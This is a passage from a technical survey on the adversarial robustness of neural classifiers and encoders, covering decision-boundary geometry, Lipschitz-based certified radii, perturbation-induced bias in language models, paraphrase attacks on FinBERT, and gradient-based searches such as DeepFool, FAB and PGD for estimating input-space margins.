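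The boundary is also close in more than one direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that flips the class, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to those already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from each direction to the next, and it usually stayed small in random directions between those they had found.

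Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because moving at right angles to the normals of all nine rival boundaries never reaches any of those boundaries. The 50 directions are therefore evidence that the boundaries curve in pixel space. They make up less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions, so isotropic noise still falls mostly outside them, but an attacker has many good directions to choose from. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away and made them flatter.

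Noise that favours some directions can be far more likely to cross the boundary than isotropic noise of the same length. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to Gaussian noise whose coordinates may be correlated or differ in size. For a flat boundary, the standard deviation of the noise along the line from z to the boundary replaces s in the formula. Suppose the noise in the 768-dimensional example keeps its length of 1.39 but is spread evenly over only ten dimensions, and the direction to the boundary lies within them. The standard deviation in that direction rises from 0.05 to 0.44, and the chance of crossing the boundary rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3.

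The gap between random and worst-case changes also affects how much performance is lost by requiring robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in a linear regression model with Gaussian data, this loss disappears as the dimension grows if the perturbations are random, but not if they are worst-case.

### Perturbations that do not average out

All these results for random noise assume that the embedding is as likely to move away from the boundary as towards it. But real perturbations often push embeddings in a consistent direction. This is the main objection to using the clean margin to predict errors under ordinary perturbations.

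If the average displacement brings z closer to the boundary by b, the chance of crossing becomes Φ(−(m − b)/s). In the running example, a shift of b = 0.1 is only 7% of the length of the noise, but it raises the chance from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 16. If b is larger than m, most perturbed inputs cross the boundary, and reducing the random part of the noise makes even more of them cross. If b is negative, the average displacement is away from the boundary, and crossing becomes less likely.

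Noise that averages to zero can still shift a unit's average output. For example, a unit that replaces negative values with zero outputs 0 when its input is 0. If noise adds or subtracts 1 from that input with equal probability, the unit outputs either 1 or 0, so its average output rises to 0.5.

Text perturbations produce consistent shifts in practice. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* measured how the embeddings of ImageNet class names move when a different phrase, such as "an image of", precedes them. The movements were almost completely correlated across 400 such phrases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that typos in Korean letters moved the internal representations of language models in a common direction, whether or not the model answered correctly.

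*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) is a partial counterexample. Adding context to statistics questions did not consistently raise or lower accuracy across 26 language models. But the test measured answers, not representations, so it would not have detected a consistent shift in representations that rarely crossed a decision boundary, or that helped on some questions and hurt on others.

### Perturbation-induced bias in language models

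Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. Let Mᵢ(x) be one output of a network, or of part of it, for the input x, and let δx be a random perturbation. They define the perturbation-induced bias at x as the average of Mᵢ(x + δx) − Mᵢ(x) over the perturbations. If this bias is large, the average perturbed representation lies far from the clean representation, so the clean margin is measured from the wrong point.

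The paper proves a limit on how far an output can move, with one term for the largest bias and another for the variance of the movement. Reducing the variance to zero leaves the bias term unchanged. The paper argues that lower sensitivity can't solve the problem either, but that claim is too strong. The bias is an average movement, which can't exceed the largest movement, so a strict enough limit on sensitivity also limits the bias.

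The experiments tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B, on classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. Format perturbations changed the template around a question, for example from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". Text perturbations added invisible characters, markup or typos. For each task, Zhou and colleagues took 200 examples and made 200 perturbed versions of each one for each type of perturbation. They kept only tasks on which the model's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was at least 70% on clean prompts and fell by more than 1% under perturbation, so the average losses describe tasks already known to be vulnerable.

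Their remedy, debiasing, estimates the bias and subtracts it from the class scores. The simplest version subtracts a constant. A more flexible version uses linear regression on the model's internal features to predict the bias. It needs pairs of clean and perturbed prompts but not the correct answers, and it adds almost no computation at run time. The table gives average results for the regression version.

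| Perturbation | Model | Accuracy lost to perturbation | Share of loss recovered | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

Subtracting an estimated shift recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in five of the six rows, so the shift probably causes much of the damage. The low figure for Llama with format changes comes largely from one task, where perturbation did little harm and debiasing did more harm than the perturbation. Without that task, the average recovery is 58%.

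Debiasing also allowed Zhou and colleagues to guarantee more predictions. An example passes their test if its embedding margin exceeds the average shift towards the boundary plus an allowance for the spread. It should then stay correct under at least 90% of perturbations. For Qwen with format changes, the share that passed rose from 9.4% to 55.7% after debiasing. For Llama it rose only from 7.9% to 17.4%. The models almost always classified perturbed versions of passing examples correctly, both before and after debiasing.

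A constant correction works only if the perturbation shifts the scores of different inputs in the same direction. Suppose two inputs have scores on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If perturbation raises both scores, raising the threshold can restore both decisions. If it pushes both scores towards the threshold, any correction that helps one input harms the other. In 16 of 23 combinations of task, model and perturbation type, Zhou and colleagues found no constant that improved both accuracy and their measure of stability on the training examples.

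The regression version can fail too. On a task about choosing the sentence that makes a story consistent, format changes lowered Olmo's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Debiasing lowered it by another 1.3 points on perturbed prompts and by 9.6 points on clean ones. On a question-answering task with text perturbations, debiasing raised Llama's accuracy by 2.3 points on perturbed prompts but lowered it by 36.3 points on clean ones. In a wider set of 24 tasks, format changes raised Llama's accuracy on eight, so those tasks had no loss to repair.

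For tasks that require a longer answer, Zhou and colleagues corrected the model's internal features along the single direction in which those features varied most. With Qwen and text perturbations, this correction recovered between 63% and 123% of the lost performance on four benchmarks when applied at the first layer, but made performance worse on all four when applied at layer 32.

Zhou and colleagues reconcile these large effects with the theory that random perturbations rarely matter in high dimensions by pointing to the small number of dimensions that the features use. Llama's final representation has 4,096 features, but within each task they varied mainly along four or five directions. If the features used all 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation would need to be about √4,096 = 64 times as long as the margin to have a good chance of changing the class. With five dimensions, it needs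 to be only about √5, or 2.2, times as long.

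## How the encoder's sensitivity changes what a margin means

With a more sensitive encoder, a smaller change to the input is enough to cross the same embedding margin. Dividing the margin by the encoder's sensitivity converts it to a distance in input space, so margins from different encoders can be compared.

### The margin-to-sensitivity ratio

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of an encoder if any two inputs at a distance r from each other have embeddings at most Lr apart. A perturbation δ of the input then moves the embedding by at most L‖δ‖. The class cannot change while this movement is shorter than the embedding margin m, so

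input margin ≥ m / L

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning a proven lower bound on the input margin.

Suppose encoder A gives a picture an embedding margin of 0.30 and has L = 6, while encoder B gives it a margin of 0.10 and has L = 1. The certified radius is 0.30/6 = 0.05 for A and 0.10/1 = 0.10 for B, so B has the stronger guarantee despite its smaller margin. A perturbation of size 0.08 could move A's embedding by as much as 0.48, enough to reach the boundary, but it moves B's by at most 0.08, which is less than B's margin. Both radii are lower bounds, so A's decision may still withstand larger perturbations than B's.

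*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a logit margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image is enough to reduce it to zero. The other network, whose design guarantees L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 0.34 by the paper's formula. The second network's margin is about thirty times smaller, but its distance is more than three times as large.

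The first proofs of this kind for individual inputs came from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. A year later, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, stated the relation in a form that suits an encoder with a linear head. Class i keeps its lead over class j as long as

sᵢ − sⱼ ≥ L ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ‖δ‖

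Dividing both sides by L‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ gives 1/L times the distance to the boundary with class j. The smallest of these values over all the other classes is m/L.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also treat the encoder and head as one network with its own constant, L_F. The certified radius is then the logit margin divided by √2 L_F. The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance r can lower the top score and raise a rival by r/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2 r.

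This version is simpler but often weaker. In the three-class example, with an encoder constant of 1, the head can stretch a movement by up to 1.38. This gives a radius of 0.20/(1.414 × 1.38), or about 0.10, compared with 0.177 from the version that treats classes separately. The simpler formula gives a smaller radius because it combines the smallest score gap with the largest stretch, although no single rival class has both.

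For other norms, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with the q-th root of 2, where q is the exponent of the dual norm. For the l-infinity norm this factor is 2, which gives the half-margin rule of *FragileFlow*. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also describes the radius for general norms.

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, it will make the same mistake for every picture within the radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

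### Stretching the embedding space

Unlike the margin alone, the ratio m/L does not depend on the scale of the embedding space. If encoder B multiplied every embedding by 10 and the readout were adjusted to match, its margin would be 1.00 and L would be 10, so the certified radius would still be 0.10.

Rescaling all embeddings to length 1 fixes their scale but does not limit the encoder's sensitivity. Suppose a perturbation shifts an embedding by 0.1, perpendicular to its direction, before rescaling. This turns an embedding of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 0.1 by 45 degrees. The encoder can therefore be very sensitive to perturbations of inputs whose embeddings are short before rescaling.

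Stretching the space unevenly changes the certified radius, m/L. Suppose an encoder takes two numbers, leaves the first as it is and multiplies the second by 100. If the readout uses only the first number and the boundary is 0.3 away, the true input margin is 0.3. But L is 100 because of the second number, which the readout ignores, so the certified radius is only 0.003.

### Why global constants are usually loose

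The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is very hard to compute, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. A layer that replaces negative values with zero has a constant of 1.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants treats the direction one layer stretches most as the direction the next layer also stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their joint constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the joint constant is still 1, but the product is over a million.

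A single constant for all inputs must also cover the steepest place in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would have nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions determine the constant used for every input, including inputs far from any transition. In their experiments, bounds on the constant that applied only near each input were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

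Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the looseness comes from in a small convolutional network. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which raises each rival class's score by the most that a perturbation of a chosen size could narrow the gap between that score and the true class's. The loss stays high until the true class scores highest even after this adjustment, so training has to increase the margin, lower the sensitivity, or both.

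| Quantity | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound on L ÷ estimated global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Estimated global constant ÷ estimated local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Smallest harmful change found ÷ radius from local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Median certified radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |

For the ordinary network, the three ratios multiply to about 82. This agrees with the medians, which were 0.012 for the certified radius and 0.97 for the smallest change that a search found to flip the class. Most of the gap comes from the layer-by-layer calculation. The estimates of the true constants use the largest gradients that the search found, so the true constants may be higher, and the calculation may account for somewhat less of the gap.

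The gains were smaller on a larger network trained to read house numbers. Compared with ordinary weight decay, the new training lowered clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4% and raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%. But the certified radius exceeded 0.029 for only a little over half of the test images. A version with a median radius above 0.08 had 86% clean accuracy.

Most large encoders today are transformers, and for these the problem is worse. Their central operation, attention, replaces each part of the input with a weighted average over all parts, and the weights depend on products of the parts. Brau and colleagues explain that because of these products, the output's rate of change has no upper limit, so no L works for every input.

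If the input values are bounded, as pixel values are, a finite Lipschitz constant usually exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous. Researchers have built versions of attention that do have a Lipschitz constant. One version bases the weights on squared distances, but its constant grows with the length of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

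### Networks with a small constant by design

The alternative is to build a network whose constant is known in advance. If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network, and one ordinary run of the model gives the certified radius. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so a perturbation passing through them stays as large as a constant of 1 allows.

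The certified radius can still underestimate the distance to the boundary. If there are two classes and the score difference can change by at most 1 per unit of input distance, the radius is the size of the score difference. It equals the distance to the boundary only if the difference grows at that maximum rate all the way from the boundary to the input, and is smaller otherwise.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Their training updates keep each matrix orthogonal. The network shifts some of its features by one position instead of using convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances can only be a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which cannot move two points farther apart.

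The table gives the accuracy of their largest model on each of three image collections. The CIFAR models also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

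The radii are small. A change of 0.14 to a CIFAR image amounts to changing one of its 3,072 colour values by 36 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step.

On the full ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained another model of the same size for larger perturbations. It classified 41.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. The best earlier Lipschitz networks in their comparison had certified accuracies of 40.7% and 14.2% at these radii. Larger models may do better still, since making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 classes.

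These results are a clear advance, but clean accuracy is much lower. CLIP reaches 68.4% on ImageNet without training on its labels, well above LipNeXt's 57.0%. LipNeXt is also a classifier, not a general-purpose encoder. Hu and colleagues leave for future work training on image-text pairs, which might produce a CLIP-like encoder with a guarantee.

A guarantee can also fail because of the software that computes it. A common method for calculating the most a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the stretch and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the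 code had left uncertified.

Rounding is a further problem because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of every step. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a program that had been formally proved correct in exact arithmetic. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores.

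### A local estimate from the gradient

For an ordinary encoder, a local estimate is usually more informative than a global guarantee. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. A small perturbation δ changes g by about ∇g(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g changes with each input value. As with a linear head, the gap shrinks fastest if δ points straight against the gradient, so the estimated distance to the boundary is

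g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The gradient replaces the difference between class vectors, as in Liu and Chan's effective margin. If the perturbation is measured in another norm, the denominator again uses the dual of that norm.

For an encoder with a linear head, the gradient is Jᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ). Here J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each embedding coordinate changes with each input value. Dividing the top and bottom of the estimate by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ gives

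estimated distance = dᵢⱼ / ‖Jᵀu‖

where u is the unit vector along wᵢ − wⱼ. The numerator is the distance to the boundary in embedding space, and the denominator is how fast the embedding can move toward that boundary per unit of input. This denominator never exceeds L, so the estimate is never smaller than the guarantee dᵢⱼ/L.

The nearest boundary in embedding space may not be the nearest in input space. In the three-class example, suppose the embedding can move toward class 2 at a rate of 3 per unit of input change, but toward class 3 at a rate of only 0.5. The estimated input distances are then 0.447/3 = 0.149 for class 2 and 0.177/0.5 = 0.354 for class 3, so class 2 is nearer in input space even though class 3 is nearer in embedding space. Calculating this ratio only for the nearest boundary in embedding space would miss the reversal, so one must calculate it for every rival class.

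The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number x and the score gap is g(x) = 1 − x². At x = 0.1, the gap is 0.99 and the gradient has size 0.2, which gives an estimated distance of 4.95. But the nearest boundary point is x = 1, only 0.9 away. The estimate is too large because the function is almost flat near the input and gets steeper toward the boundary.

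Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem turns the estimate into a guarantee. It replaces the gradient at x with the largest gradient within a distance R of x. A perturbation shorter than R can close the gap no faster than this gradient allows. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance equal to the gap divided by the size of this gradient, or within R if R is smaller. The best R is the one that makes the guaranteed distance largest. In the example, the largest gradient within R has size 0.2 + 2R, and the best R guarantees a distance of 0.66. A global constant would give no guarantee here, because the gradient of x² grows without limit.

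The theorem is exact for a linear classifier, but the largest gradient in a region is hard to bound for deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out bounds for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods such as support vector machines, and warned that the calculation grows rapidly with more layers.

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues used the first-order estimate to train networks in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). Their loss penalises any example whose estimated distance to the boundary is below a chosen value. They also applied the estimate to hidden layers by taking the gradient with respect to a layer's output instead of the input. At the embedding just before a linear head, this gradient is wᵢ − wⱼ, so the estimate equals the exact distance to the boundary in embedding space. Networks penalised at all layers withstood attacks better than networks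 penalised only at the input.

Zhang and colleagues use the relation in reverse to detect attacks. If a perturbation of size ε or less has changed an input's class, the boundary must lie within ε of the perturbed input, so that input's logit margin is at most a fixed multiple of Lε. A detector can therefore reject every input with a margin below this limit. The researchers estimate L near each input because no useful global value is available for a standard network. If the estimate is too low, the detector may miss these attacks without any warning.

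On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every attacked image in the tests, but the conditions for a proof held for only 62% to 82% of those images. Refusing inputs with small margins also meant refusing clean images, 93.6% of them for one detector at ε = 0.5. Adversarially training the network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

### Sensitivity for text

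Counting edits is one way to measure the size of a change to a text, and Brau and colleagues describe certificates based on such counts. The number of edits is an unreliable measure of how much the meaning changes, because a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning and a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use a second embedding model, the proxy embedder, to measure how much a paraphrase changes a text's meaning. The target embedder is the encoder of the classifier under attack. A paraphrase is within a budget η if it moves the proxy embedding by at most η. Because proxy embeddings have length 1, this is the same as keeping the cosine between the original and paraphrased texts' proxy embeddings at 1 − η²/2 or higher. The attacker looks for a paraphrase within this budget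 that moves the target embedding across the decision boundary.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe small rewordings of a sentence by a list of numbers u, with u = 0 for the original, so that they can use derivatives. This is a local approximation, because real paraphrases do not vary continuously. The target and proxy embedders have Jacobians J_M and J_P at u = 0, so a small rewording u moves the target embedding by about ‖J_M u‖ and the proxy embedding by about ‖J_P u‖.

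The attackability index λ* is the largest possible value of

‖J_M u‖² / ‖J_P u‖²

λ* is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair J_Mᵀ J_M and J_Pᵀ J_P. It is high if some rewording barely moves the proxy but moves the target a long way. If a paraphrase can move the proxy by at most η, it can move the target embedding by at most η√λ*, so √λ* acts as a local Lipschitz constant. In this approximation, no paraphrase within that budget can flip a prediction whose embedding margin γ is at least η√λ*.

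That condition assumes that the target's largest movement is aimed at the boundary. For a two-class linear readout with a unit weight vector w, only movement along w matters. The readout sensitivity is

Σ = wᵀ J_M (J_Pᵀ J_P)⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

Its square root is the farthest that the target embedding can move along w per unit of budget, so Σ is never larger than λ*. In the linear approximation, a flip is possible exactly when η√Σ > γ. The adjusted margin is therefore

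Z = γ / √Σ

Z is the smallest budget at which the linear approximation allows a flip. If the input has its own ordinary distance, so that no proxy is needed, Z reduces to the first-order estimate. Stretching the target's embedding space multiplies γ and √Σ by the same factor, so Z does not change.

Suppose a sentence can be reworded in two ways that move its embedding in perpendicular directions, in both the proxy and the target. One unit of the first moves the proxy embedding by 1 and the target embedding by 1, straight toward the boundary. One unit of the second moves the proxy embedding by only 0.1 and the target embedding by 0.5, but parallel to the boundary. The second moves the target embedding five times as far as the proxy embedding, so λ* is 5² = 25. Only the first affects the class, so Σ is 1. With an embedding margin of 0.3, the guarantee based on λ* covers budgets up to 0.3/5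 = 0.06, while Z is 0.3.

The budget is only as reliable as the proxy. If a rewording changes the target embedding but leaves the proxy embedding unchanged, λ* is infinite. If the proxy gives "profit rose" and "profit fell" nearly the same embedding, the method treats them as paraphrases, and a classifier that correctly separates them looks fragile.

### The FinBERT experiment

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested these quantities on FinBERT, a language model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The proxy was a small Sentence-BERT model, which produces embeddings for comparing sentences. They drew 200 sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. Because there were three classes, they measured the margin against the rival class with the smallest score gap. As in the earlier example, that class is not necessarily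 the one with the nearest boundary.

The Jacobians come from two methods. The first replaces each word or word fragment with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, so that the weights can change smoothly. The second uses real paraphrases from an existing attack, with a median of 35 per sentence, and treats the change in embedding caused by each paraphrase as one direction. It worked for 185 sentences.

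λ* was far larger than the readout sensitivity, with a median ratio of about 110 for word mixtures and 30 for paraphrases. Because the margin is divided by the square root of the sensitivity, the guarantee based on λ* was typically smaller than Z by a factor of about 11 for word mixtures and 5 for paraphrases. The rewordings that moved FinBERT's embedding furthest mostly did not move it toward the decision boundary.

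To test whether Z predicts actual flips, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ran FinBERT on every paraphrase. For each sentence, they recorded the smallest proxy distance at which a paraphrase changed the predicted class. They then compared this distance with Z in two ways:

- Z separated sentences that had a flip within the median budget from those that did not with an AUC of 0.91. This means that a randomly chosen sentence with a flip had a lower Z than a randomly chosen one without a flip about 91% of the time.
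- Among the 184 sentences with a flip at any distance, the Spearman correlation between Z and the smallest flip distance was 0.58. This measure compares the two rank orders, and 1 would mean that they were identical.

Z was much less accurate as an estimate of the budget itself, and every flip required a larger budget than Z. With word mixtures, the linear approximation matched the actual movement up to a budget of about 0.03, after which the embedding moved less than predicted. The paraphrases in the test all exceeded a budget of 0.25, well outside the range where the approximation had held. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend Z for ranking sentences by vulnerability, not for predicting the exact budget of an attack.

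The share of vulnerable sentences shows the same problem. At the largest budgets, the linear approximation predicted that 97% of sentences could be flipped, while a search through all the available paraphrases reached the boundary for about 39%. Part of the gap arises because the paraphrases covered the direction toward the boundary poorly, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is robust. The search also counted only crossings of the boundary with the chosen rival, and only by paraphrases within the budget. This may explain why far more sentences, 184, flipped in some way.

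The AUC of 0.91 probably overstates how well Z would predict new attacks, because with the paraphrase method, Σ already includes how far each paraphrase moves FinBERT's score, and the same paraphrases then determine whether the sentence counts as flipped. The reported figures also cover Z alone, so we can't tell how much better it predicts flips than the plain embedding margin. A stricter test would calculate both measures from one set of paraphrases and count the flips in another.

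## How the distance is estimated in input space

The exact input margin of a large network takes too long to compute, but it can be bounded from above and below. The size of any input change that flips the class is an upper bound, because the margin is the size of the smallest such change. A certificate, such as a Lipschitz bound, gives a lower bound.

### Why the exact distance is out of reach

Many networks consist of linear layers and units that replace negative values with zero. Each unit is on when it passes its value through and off when it outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Many combinations never occur, but no known method always quickly finds the one that contains the nearest boundary point. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that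 checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

*Reluplex* also introduced a program that can check whether any change up to a given size flips the class. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses such checks to find the distance. Suppose an ordinary attack has found a change of size 0.8 that flips the class, so the distance is between 0 and 0.8. If the program shows that no change up to 0.4 flips the class, the distance is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the next check covers changes up to 0.6. Ten checks narrow the range to less than 0.001.

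Exact methods are slow. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), checking one input to a network with 300 hidden units can take a few hours. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presented an exact method that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones on small MNIST networks. But according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limits what they can represent.

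Exact distances for small networks are useful for checking methods that need less computation. In the mixed integer programming experiments, the best certified lower bound in the l-infinity norm was less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

### Both bounds for a text classifier

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, calculated upper and lower bounds on the distance for classifiers of film reviews and news. These networks take each word as a vector, and the distance is how far a text's word vectors can move before its class changes. This distance is an input margin because the word vectors are the classifier's input, although the paper calls their space an embedding space.

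For the upper bound, they replaced words with close neighbours of a suitable grammatical type and looked for a replacement that changed the class. For example, replacing "U.S." with "China" in a science and technology news item changed its class to "World".

For the lower bound, they took a box around the text's word vectors and calculated the range of values the network could produce from it, layer by layer. To keep the calculation manageable, they bounded each unit's response with straight lines, which makes the ranges too wide. If the original class scores highest over the whole final range, no point in the box can change the class. The largest box that passes this test gives the lower bound, which usually underestimates the distance because the ranges are too wide.

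In their illustration, replacing "strange" with "odd" can't change the class because the change is smaller than the lower bound. The size of the change when a word is replaced with "timeless" falls between the two bounds, so the method can't guarantee that the class stays the same. For some film reviews, the lower bound exceeded the width of the entire space of word vectors, which proves that no single-word replacement in those reviews, sensible or not, can change the class.

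### Searching with gradients

Searches for the smallest class-changing perturbation usually follow the gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. It treats the network as linear near the current point and moves to the nearest boundary of that linear version. If the class has not changed, it recalculates the gradient and moves again. The first move reaches the nearest boundary point exactly if the classifier is linear, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the result for a deep network is not guaranteed to be the smallest change.

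DeepFool is fast but often overestimates the distance. Each move takes the shortest path from the current point, not from the original input, so sideways movements can add up. It also stops as soon as the class changes, even if it has overshot the boundary. In the earlier example with score gap g(x) = 1 − x² and input x = 0.1, the first move goes to x = 5.05. The class has changed there, so DeepFool reports a distance of 4.95, although the boundary is 0.9 away.

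*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, a method designed to avoid this. At each step, FAB finds the points on the predicted boundary nearest to the current point and to the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the class changes, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues from there. In the example, the distance found falls from 4.95 to 2.29, 1.21, 0.92 and then 0.90. The example leaves out a small deliberate overshoot that helps FAB cross the boundary. FAB finishes with a short search along the line between its best result and the original input.

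Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made popular, searches for a class change within a preset distance limit, such as 0.25. It takes small steps in the direction that most increases the loss, and whenever a step goes past the limit, it moves back to the nearest point within the limit. Each run shows only whether the search found a class change within that limit. To estimate a margin, one has to repeat the search with several limits, whereas one run of FAB gives a distance for each input and therefore an estimate of robust accuracy at every limit.

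PGD can also fail because the gradient is too small to follow, a problem called gradient masking. This can happen when a model's scores are on a large scale, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then almost zero for correctly classified inputs. A computer may round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction and makes the model appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the scores does not affect FAB, because FAB divides the score gap by the gradient of that gap, so the scale cancels.

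The distance that all these searches report is never smaller than the true margin, because any class change they find is real, but it can be much larger if they miss a closer one. A weak search therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Searching in random directions

The search can also be done without gradients, as in Empirical Boundary Distance, a measure from *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021). The method moves an input along each of a set of random directions, all at right angles to each other, until the predicted class changes, and records the shortest distance. The score is the average of these shortest distances over many inputs.

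The shortest distance to the boundary found along random directions is a valid upper bound on the true distance, but usually a very loose one, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly parallel to the boundary. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along even the best of 1,000 random directions is about 120 times the shortest distance.

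On CIFAR-10, the measure gave a plausible ranking. An undefended network scored 3.5, and four networks trained to resist attacks scored between 9.0 and 10.0. On ImageNet, however, an undefended network scored 35.2, while three of the four defended networks scored between 18.1 and 26.1. Yet the undefended network's accuracy was 0% under every gradient attack Guo and colleagues tried.

Those attacks also succeeded against the defended networks on most images, so they do not show clearly which network has the largest margins. But Guo and colleagues separately counted the small gradient steps needed to change the class, and the undefended network needed the fewest, 2.2 compared with 3.0 to 19.9 for the others. Empirical Boundary Distance may therefore be informative about random noise, but it is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest boundary.

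### What short searches miss

Even a gradient search can be misleading if it stops too early. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* by running PGD for 10 steps and then for 200. They froze 42 pretrained vision encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and trained a linear head for each on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The test used 994 images and perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.25. For each encoder, they kept only the images it classified correctly. An image survived if its true class still scored higher than the clean image's runner-up class.

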